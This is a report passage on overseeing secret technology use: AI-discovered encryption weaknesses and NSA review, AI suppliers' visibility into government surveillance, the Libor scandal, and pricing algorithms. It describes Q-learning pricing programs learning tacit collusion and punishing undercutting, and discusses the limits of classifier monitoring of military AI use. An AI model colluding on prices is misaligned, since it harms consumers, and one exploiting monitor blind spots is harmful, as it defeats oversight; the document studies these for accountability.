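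A spy agency can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until it can read them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarising a presidential order from June, wrote that foreign actors may already be doing this. By December the NSA was saying that adversaries were doing it.

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the danger to a sum. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until its sender switches to safer encryption, and *z* the years until an opponent can break the old kind. Some messages will be exposed if

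*x* + *y* > *z*

Medical records might need to stay secret for 30 years. Switching to new encryption protects only what a hospital sends after the switch. If the switch takes five years and an attacker needs 20 years to break the old encryption, the attacker will be able to read a record copied today for the last ten of its 30 years.

An opponent who breaks a key can read years of stored messages, whereas one who learns to forge signatures can forge them only from then on. The June order reflects this difference. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order gave agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2031 to replace their digital signatures.

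### From public records to private reports

The first results of 2026 were public. For decades people have competed to factor a set of published RSA numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its AI agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude, the company's model. Anyone can check these records by multiplying the factors together. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Anyone who still had a key of that length therefore had good reason to replace it.

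In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one affects older protections for digital signatures and the other affects the factoring of keys in bulk.

The companies were also talking to the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

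On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced new measures to move classified systems to post-quantum encryption, which it presented as protection against quantum computers. That was a real reason to move, but if VandeHei is right, the agency by then had a second reason that the people responsible for everyone else's encryption did not know about.

The public heard about the private findings in a confusing week. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate work in which its AI found theoretical weaknesses in lattice methods. The company had first shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

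Two days later the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes the unpublished findings from the lattice papers and reports that only the unpublished ones concern standards in use today. Many readers had assumed that the announcement was about the lattice papers.

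### How serious the threat is

In their joint notice on 2 December, the three agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It also told them to find and remove several methods it does not currently approve for those networks, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say anyone had broken these methods, and it accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

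These notices do not strictly contradict each other. A threat that is years away can justify starting at once if the work takes years, as Mosca's sum shows. The agencies also denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so a few targets could still be in immediate danger. Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

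On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised to reconsider how long the older methods would remain adequate. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, notes in the critical account *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's assessment seems to cover only the published lattice papers. NIST writes the civilian standards, so its silence about the private findings left businesses without guidance from the body they would normally ask.

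Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

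The companies did not name the affected encryption methods or explain how badly the findings weakened them. They withheld their techniques and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say whether they had both found the same weaknesses. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the statement whether the findings are a small theoretical advance or one that would let a rich government read bank traffic.

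People tried to supply the missing information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Bruce Schneier, who had warned against Dual_EC in 2007, wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in one widely used elliptic curve. He added that cryptographers, unlike most people, may call a method "broken" if it is merely weaker than its designers promised. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the notices. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price.

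### The reported pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. Faisal's summary of that story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), adds that the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) traces how other outlets added to the story over the following days.

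Reuters published the most detailed report on 6 December. Geo News reprinted it as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which cites two unnamed people who said that Google had also paused its work. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November, the month of Google's RSA announcement. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research, limit what commercial users could do with AI models, and give the agency a "first look" at any significant findings.

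On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts still conflict. The companies' joint statement announced no pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to one. But several news organisations independently reported a request, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about this research. Some government intervention therefore seems likely, though its terms are unclear.

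### Who can check the NSA's review

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". He named no models or officials, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or whether the models were dangerous.

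Secrecy makes such a review hard to judge. If the NSA stopped a model that could have broken hospital encryption, it did a great service that nobody can credit. If it delayed a model because the model would have helped people find flaws that the NSA was using, the victims would be the people whose phones and computers had those flaws, and they would not know that the model existed.

The companies know what the NSA asked of them, so any misuse would most likely be detected through them. But a company that wants government contracts, or a quick review of its next model, has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency. Some new laws require AI companies to report on their internal use of models, but those laws do not apply to the NSA.

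Congress's intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general could demand the files. But during the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, the committees could not tell the public what they knew, and the inspector general missed an ongoing violation. The FISA Court reviews surveillance, not AI models. The privacy board covers counterterrorism, and it lost its quorum in 2025.

If the NSA ordered a company to stop its research, the company could challenge the order in an ordinary court. It could show standing much more easily than the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. But if the agency only asked and the company agreed, there may be no order for a judge to review, and the company is unlikely to sue. Academics who lost access to the models would have to show that the government, and not the company's own policy, had caused their loss.

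The legal authority for the review is also uncertain. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) says it is unclear what authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of encryption technology. The government's usual power to classify information covers what it owns, produces or controls, which does not obviously include a theorem that a company proves with its own money and computers. The NSA can ask for cooperation without settling these questions, which may be part of the appeal of an informal arrangement.

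### An agency that breaks and protects codes

The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and also protects the American government's own. A newly discovered weakness helps the agency read foreign messages while it stays secret, but usually helps protect American ones only once people know enough to fix it. The agency faced the same conflict when it helped to rig Crypto AG's machines.

A "first look" would worsen the conflict. Suppose a company reports a weakness to the NSA in March and they agree to publish it the following March. For twelve months, the agency could read messages that depend on the weak method, including any it had stored from earlier years. It might do so only against terrorists and hostile governments, and it might be right to. But any other country that found the weakness could also read the messages of everyone else using the method, and the agency deciding how long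 they waited would benefit from the delay.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make a similar choice about software flaws. The White House published its rules in 2017 as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have a few days to object to the proposed decision. A board then weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying. The board's members come from the intelligence agencies, the Justice Department and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the product's maker, normally within about a week. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

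Misjudging this balance can cause harm. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix that March, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

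The process is a poor fit for the 2026 findings because no single company can repair mathematics that thousands of products share, the way Microsoft can repair Windows, and replacing it takes years. The rules also govern only what the government tells others about flaws it knows of. They give it no power to silence a company that discovers a flaw itself, and they allow agreements with private partners to restrict disclosure. Soghoian thinks the process is biased, and outsiders can't see how well it works. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but the published figures did not show how many it had kept secret.

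No one outside the government knows whether the NSA found the weaknesses before the AI companies did. Soghoian points out that the companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", and that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. If the NSA did know about the weaknesses, it may have been using them to read messages for years, and the people who wrote those messages could not have noticed.

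### Secrecy or open research

Anthropic and OpenAI want to continue the research but keep their methods secret. They argue in the joint statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. There is a good argument for secrecy here, because publishing a method for breaking encryption would help attackers at once, while defenders would need years to replace the encryption. A rival would know where to look from just the name of the affected encryption method. Defenders also need the details less than usual, because they are advised to move to post-quantum encryption whichever older method is weak.

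But an organisation with 500 systems and money to upgrade 50 this year needs to know which are most at risk. Soghoian fears a panicked version of the preparations for the year 2000, without the years of planning, and warns that rushed upgrades can shut down important services. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to represent the government. That role for NIST would be closer to the formal arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes the June order as putting the budget office and the national cyber director in charge of the migration, with guidance from the Commerce Department (NIST's parent), the NSA and Homeland Security.

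The proposed limits on research divide people more sharply. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing in *Fortune* in December, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the work, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argues that the restrictions would leave Americans more exposed. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for encryption hardware to which the government would hold spare keys. An outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. If only cleared researchers had been allowed to study such systems, Blaze might never have examined it.

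Whether a pause helps depends largely on how a hostile government would be most likely to learn of a weakness. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the American companies' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. If China is more likely to find the weaknesses with its own models, a pause mainly delays defenders. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. Those estimates are of general ability, and the lead may be larger or smaller in cryptography.

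The available evidence favours the second view. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that other laboratories with good models can too. Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Yet a short pause might have been sensible while the companies improved their security, and VandeHei's report that they largely police themselves gives that idea some support.

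Secrecy about the review itself is much harder to defend. The NSA could publish the legal basis for its requests, the number of models it had delayed and the longest it would hold back a finding, without helping anyone break a cipher. Researchers who report software flaws often give the maker about 90 days before they publish. Replacing encryption takes far longer, but a fixed publication date, even one several years away, would keep the secrecy from becoming permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing their methods.

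## What AI suppliers can see of their customers' surveillance

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and several of those companies forbid mass surveillance, usually in a usage policy, the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do. A supplier that can see how customers use its product could act as a kind of auditor where victims, journalists and courts have no access. How much it can see depends on the product. OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT. Microsoft knows how much storage and computing each customer rents, but says it does not read what they store. Anthropic can't see how the US military uses its models on classified networks.

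### The accounts that OpenAI banned

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were working on tools to monitor social media. It inferred from "behavioral patterns and other findings" that the accounts were probably run from China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes how the users used ChatGPT to write sales pitches, analyse documents and debug the tools' code. The pitches described software that would gather reports of anti-China protests in the West as they happened and pass them to the Chinese authorities, without the protesters having any way of knowing.

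The software ran on one of Meta's Llama models, not ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Bans Accounts Misusing ChatGPT for Surveillance and Influence Campaigns* (Lakshmanan, 2025). These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so Meta could not see the software at work. OpenAI learned of it only because its developers also used ChatGPT for coding and paperwork, which a more careful team would have done with the downloaded model too.

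OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Only a few of them involved surveillance. One user had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, by comparing transport bookings with police records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who had told ChatGPT about a campaign against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet and found activity that matched some of the tactics and was aimed at "dissidents and critics around the world".

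These reports are useful because the people under surveillance could hardly have discovered any of this themselves. But they can't show how common such projects are, because they cover only the accounts that OpenAI caught and chose to write about, and the company has noted that the groups it bans increasingly use several models. Google and Anthropic publish similar reports about their own users, but nobody can write one about people who run downloaded models in private.

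The reports are also little evidence of how OpenAI would treat an important customer. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it lost almost no revenue by banning these users. A government with a large contract would be harder to ban.

Reading prompts also intrudes on users' privacy. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a company that searches all of it for signs of misuse is itself monitoring many innocent people.

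### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers

In late 2021 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, met the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. The commander won his support for giving the unit a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. From 2022 the unit used Azure to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and could replay and analyse them later. Davies and Abraham (2025) revealed the system on 6 August 2025 in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, a joint investigation by *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and Israeli intelligence, some of whom said the calls had helped the military prepare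 air strikes.

JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* puts the archive's reported size at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in European data centres. If all of it was audio at about one megabyte a minute, that is some 133 million hours, or about a day of recordings for every Palestinian in the two territories. Many Palestinians assumed that Israel listened to some calls, but they could not have known that an American company was storing theirs in Europe, or that the company's terms of service forbade this.

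Microsoft had already looked for misuse once. In May 2025, after employee protests and earlier press reports, it said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's servers, and the company couldn't see them because it had promised its customers not to look.

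Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft opened a second review, which it called urgent. *The Guardian* reported that executives feared some staff in Israel had withheld information during the first one. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* reports that on 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". This included evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records and had not read the ministry's data.

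The billing records were a weak clue to the surveillance, because an army might also need thousands of terabytes for drone video, and the invoice for that would look much the same. Once journalists reported what was in the storage, the records helped to confirm it.

Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's cloud storage and AI services. Arab News' *Microsoft terminates Israel's access to technology it used for mass surveillance* notes that Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel continued, and Amnesty International pointed out that the company still supplied the defence ministry with other products. The recordings had probably gone by then, as *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. There is no sign that the surveillance ended when Microsoft stopped taking part in it.

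Microsoft later gave employees a formal way to report concerns about how customers use its technology. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate. A regulator could demand to see data that Microsoft had promised not to look at, but only if the data or a record of it still existed.

Microsoft has a good reason for its promise, since hospitals, banks and most governments would not rent storage from a company that read their files. A supplier could still ask more of its riskiest customers, for instance by making a spy agency declare what it stores and accept an outside inspection. The agency might refuse and go elsewhere, as Unit 8200 apparently did.

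### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. The agencies access a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Its usage policy allows some work that Anthropic forbids for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But the policy has always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human in control.

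The judge, Rita Lin, called this ban "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, and it can't alter a model or switch it off once the military has installed it. Ordinary Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

The Pentagon did not seem troubled by any of this at first. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any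 lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. His memo requires the military to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

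The formal notice arrived on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the official who had written its four-page justification, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "we are very close here".

One of Michael's reasons was a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length, says that press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation. A supplier that can't see prompts has to hear about possible misuse from others and then ask about it, and other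 suppliers now know that the Pentagon may hold such a question against them.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the first label in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The law behind that label concerns sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin added that the department remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

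On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. It accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and that the department could not go on using models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

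On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second label stays in force in the meantime.

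Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could neither see nor control its models on military networks. For the same reason, it could not have known whether the military was respecting the ban on mass surveillance.

### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military operates, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A restriction can also cause trouble at a critical moment. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over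 lawful military uses". If every supplier had its own bans, officers would have to remember which model they were using to know what they could ask it to do.

Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It objects to domestic surveillance on the grounds that the law has not kept up with AI. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. That mattered less when nobody had time to go through millions of records, but a model could use them to work out where each person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the person using it intended.

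What counts as "lawful" also depends on who interprets the law. Government lawyers and the FISA Court considered the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lawful for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. During those years, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had no contractual reason to object. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* makes a similar argument about how far officials have stretched what counts as legal.

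The Pentagon has a stronger argument about who should decide. A private company answers to its owners and can change its policy whenever it likes, whereas voters can replace a government. But this argument holds only if someone outside the department can find out when it breaks the law or interprets it too loosely. Anthropic's ban would not have given any outsider that ability.

### What OpenAI can check at the Pentagon

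OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which let the department use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, the two sides added a commitment that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance, including with personal data it had bought. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

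OpenAI claims much more visibility than Anthropic had. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates, including classifiers, programs that examine how people use a model and flag possible violations. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. The company says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that the department respects OpenAI's limits.

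If this monitoring works, somebody outside the government will be watching how the military uses AI on secret networks, which would be a real improvement. But improper use is hard to detect. Suppose the military sends a million prompts a day and ten of them involve improper surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of improper prompts and wrongly flags one innocent prompt in a thousand will flag about 1,009 prompts a day, of which nine are improper. Staff then have to find those nine, and they may not be able to do so from the prompts alone, because a request to summarise 500 text messages looks the same whether or not the analyst has a warrant.

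The added clauses forbid "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it is unclear whether they cover reading Americans' messages that the government collected while targeting foreigners, as it did under Section 702.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. That might be a serious penalty, but the company would have to be willing to impose it on a large customer that had just tried to shut a competitor out of all military business. OpenAI's cleared staff could not tell the public what they had seen in a classified system, just as Senator Wyden could not publicly correct Clapper. Outsiders know the agreement mainly through the passages OpenAI chose to publish, and Notebookcheck observed that the published summary left out the contract's value, the models it covers and the scope of the rollout.

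Some people at OpenAI were uneasy. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher there, welcomed the new wording but wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the underlying problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the AI model, whose answers even its makers can't fully explain. The outer box is national security secrecy, which hides from the public what an agency uses the model for and what happens as a result.

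Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. Suppose an agency uses a model to search the records of ten million people and pick 200 for closer surveillance. A senator with a security clearance could see the 200 names, but probably couldn't tell whether the model had picked them for good reasons or because they wrote in Arabic. A university researcher might be able to find such a bias by testing the model on thousands of invented records, but wouldn't know the list exists. Very few people have both the clearance and the skill, and most of them work for the agency or its suppliers.

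In the 2020 article *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks suggested that technology companies could do some of the checking that the public can't, because they often know about secret government activity. This only works if the company can see the activity. If officials used Claude Gov to track Americans through purchased location data, Anthropic would not see it. The FISA Court probably wouldn't either, since the government does not need the court's permission to buy data. The contractor that runs the platform might notice, but it depends on the same customer. The remaining overseers are the department's own lawyers, its inspector general and the committees of Congress, and overseers of that kind did not discover the NSA's alert list or the FBI's participants filter for years.

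So in practice, a supplier's ban is an extra rule for the government's own overseers to enforce. It may still help, because most officials try to keep to a contract, and an employee who objects to a project can point to a written promise. It would help more if those overseers had evidence to work from, and Claude Gov may already produce some. An inspector general who received its risk scores and the highest-scoring prompts could look for breaches without showing Anthropic anything classified.

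## Quiet market manipulation: Libor, pricing algorithms and trading agents

Misuse can stay hidden even when its traces are public. Every working day for years, the world's biggest banks estimated what they would pay to borrow money, and anyone who paid for a financial data service could see each bank's estimate. Some banks skewed their estimates to make money for their own traders, and regulators did not fine any of them for it until 2012.

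### Libor

The estimates went into the London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor), a benchmark that contracts used to set interest. For example, a company might agree to pay Libor plus two percentage points. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* says that more than $300 trillion of loans and over half of the flexible-rate mortgages in the United States depended on Libor.

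The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays, explains how Libor was calculated. For the dollar rate, sixteen banks gave estimates, and a data company dropped the four highest and the four lowest and averaged the other eight. If one of those eight banks lowered its figure by a basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed among the eight, Libor fell by an eighth of a basis point. A figure low enough to be dropped could still lower Libor, because it moved another low figure into the average.

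Barclays' traders held contracts whose payments depended on Libor on particular days. In March 2006, one trader told the employee who submitted the bank's Libor estimates that about $80 billion of contracts would reset the following Monday. On that sum, one basis point over three months is worth $2 million, so an eighth of a basis point is worth $250,000. A family with a $200,000 mortgage tied to the same rate would gain or lose about 63 cents from that eighth-point change. That Monday, the submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting".

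The FSA found at least 173 such requests about dollar Libor between January 2005 and May 2009, and others about the yen and euro rates. The traders were open about it inside the bank, and one used to shout across the room to check that no colleague wanted the rate to move the other way. The FSA compared 111 of the requests with the figures Barclays submitted, and about 70% of the figures were consistent with the requests.

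Barclays had a second reason to submit low figures during the financial crisis, because reporting high borrowing costs made a bank look as if it was in trouble. From September 2007, managers therefore told the submitters to lower their figures, a practice known as lowballing. Staff raised concerns about Libor three times in 2007 and 2008 with the bank's compliance department, which failed to deal with them.

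### How the rigging came to light

Journalists were the first to raise doubts in public. In April and May 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks' estimates looked too low compared with what investors were paying to insure against those banks' default. The newspaper conceded that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating Libor" (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012, *Libor manipulation?*).

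Those economists had circulated their own tests in August 2008. They used statistical screening, searching ordinary market data for patterns that honest behaviour would be unlikely to produce. Dollar Libor had barely moved for months before the crisis, while comparable rates fluctuated. Most of the banks had also submitted identical figures, although investors considered some of them riskier than others. The economists found this questionable but did not conclude that the banks had materially shifted the rate.

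Abrantes-Metz and Sokol argue in *The Lessons from Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* that regulators or the banks would probably have discovered the wrongdoing if they had run such screens. That is plausible for lowballing, which pushed figures in one direction for months. It is much less plausible for the traders' requests, which moved one bank's figure by a basis point or two, up on some days and down on others. These changes look like ordinary noise. The FSA could match them to requests only because it already had the traders' messages.

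The FSA's review of its own conduct supports this. Its auditors searched 17 million records, read 97,000 documents closely and found 26 that referred to lowballing or could have been read that way. The clearest were two telephone calls from Barclays in the spring of 2008. The auditors found nothing that could have alerted the regulator to the traders' manipulation. According to the FSA, every authority involved, in Britain and abroad, discovered that manipulation only as a by-product of inquiries into lowballing. It added that regulators "cannot have supervisors in every dealing room" and put more hope in whistleblowers and in banks reporting themselves. The FSA was also not responsible for regulating Libor submissions at the time.

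The FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, more than seven years after the first requests in the FSA's evidence. Banks eventually paid over $9 billion in fines worldwide. The European Union waived Barclays' fine because the bank had revealed the cartel. Britain began regulating Libor submissions in April 2013 and made it a crime to give misleading information for a benchmark. The financial industry has since phased Libor out.

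The criminal cases went badly for British prosecutors, who won convictions against nine bankers but saw juries acquit 11 others, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) overturned two convictions, the first to be quashed. Banks' Libor submissions were opinions about borrowing costs, and an opinion is false only if the person giving it does not hold it. The trial judge had told the jury that any figure influenced by a trader's interests was automatically dishonest, but the jury should have decided that for itself. The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Tom Hayes, the best known of the traders.

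In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed six more rate-rigging convictions, leaving only one of the nine in place. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that one of the six belonged to Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

The Libor traders had to ask someone for a favour, usually in writing. Pricing software may leave no such evidence. Suppose two petrol stations across the road from each other each use a program that can match the other's price within minutes. Neither station gains customers by cutting its price, because the other matches the cut. With enough trial and error, the programs can learn this and stop cutting prices, even though nobody told them to and they never communicated. Economists call this tacit collusion.

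They often measure it with an index of profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each firm earns 18, compared with 10 under full competition and 20 if the two acted as a monopoly, the index is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8. The firms have captured 80% of what they could gain by not competing.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known simulation. Its pricing programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices both firms had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table after every round. With two firms, the profit gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale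 where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter members from cutting prices.

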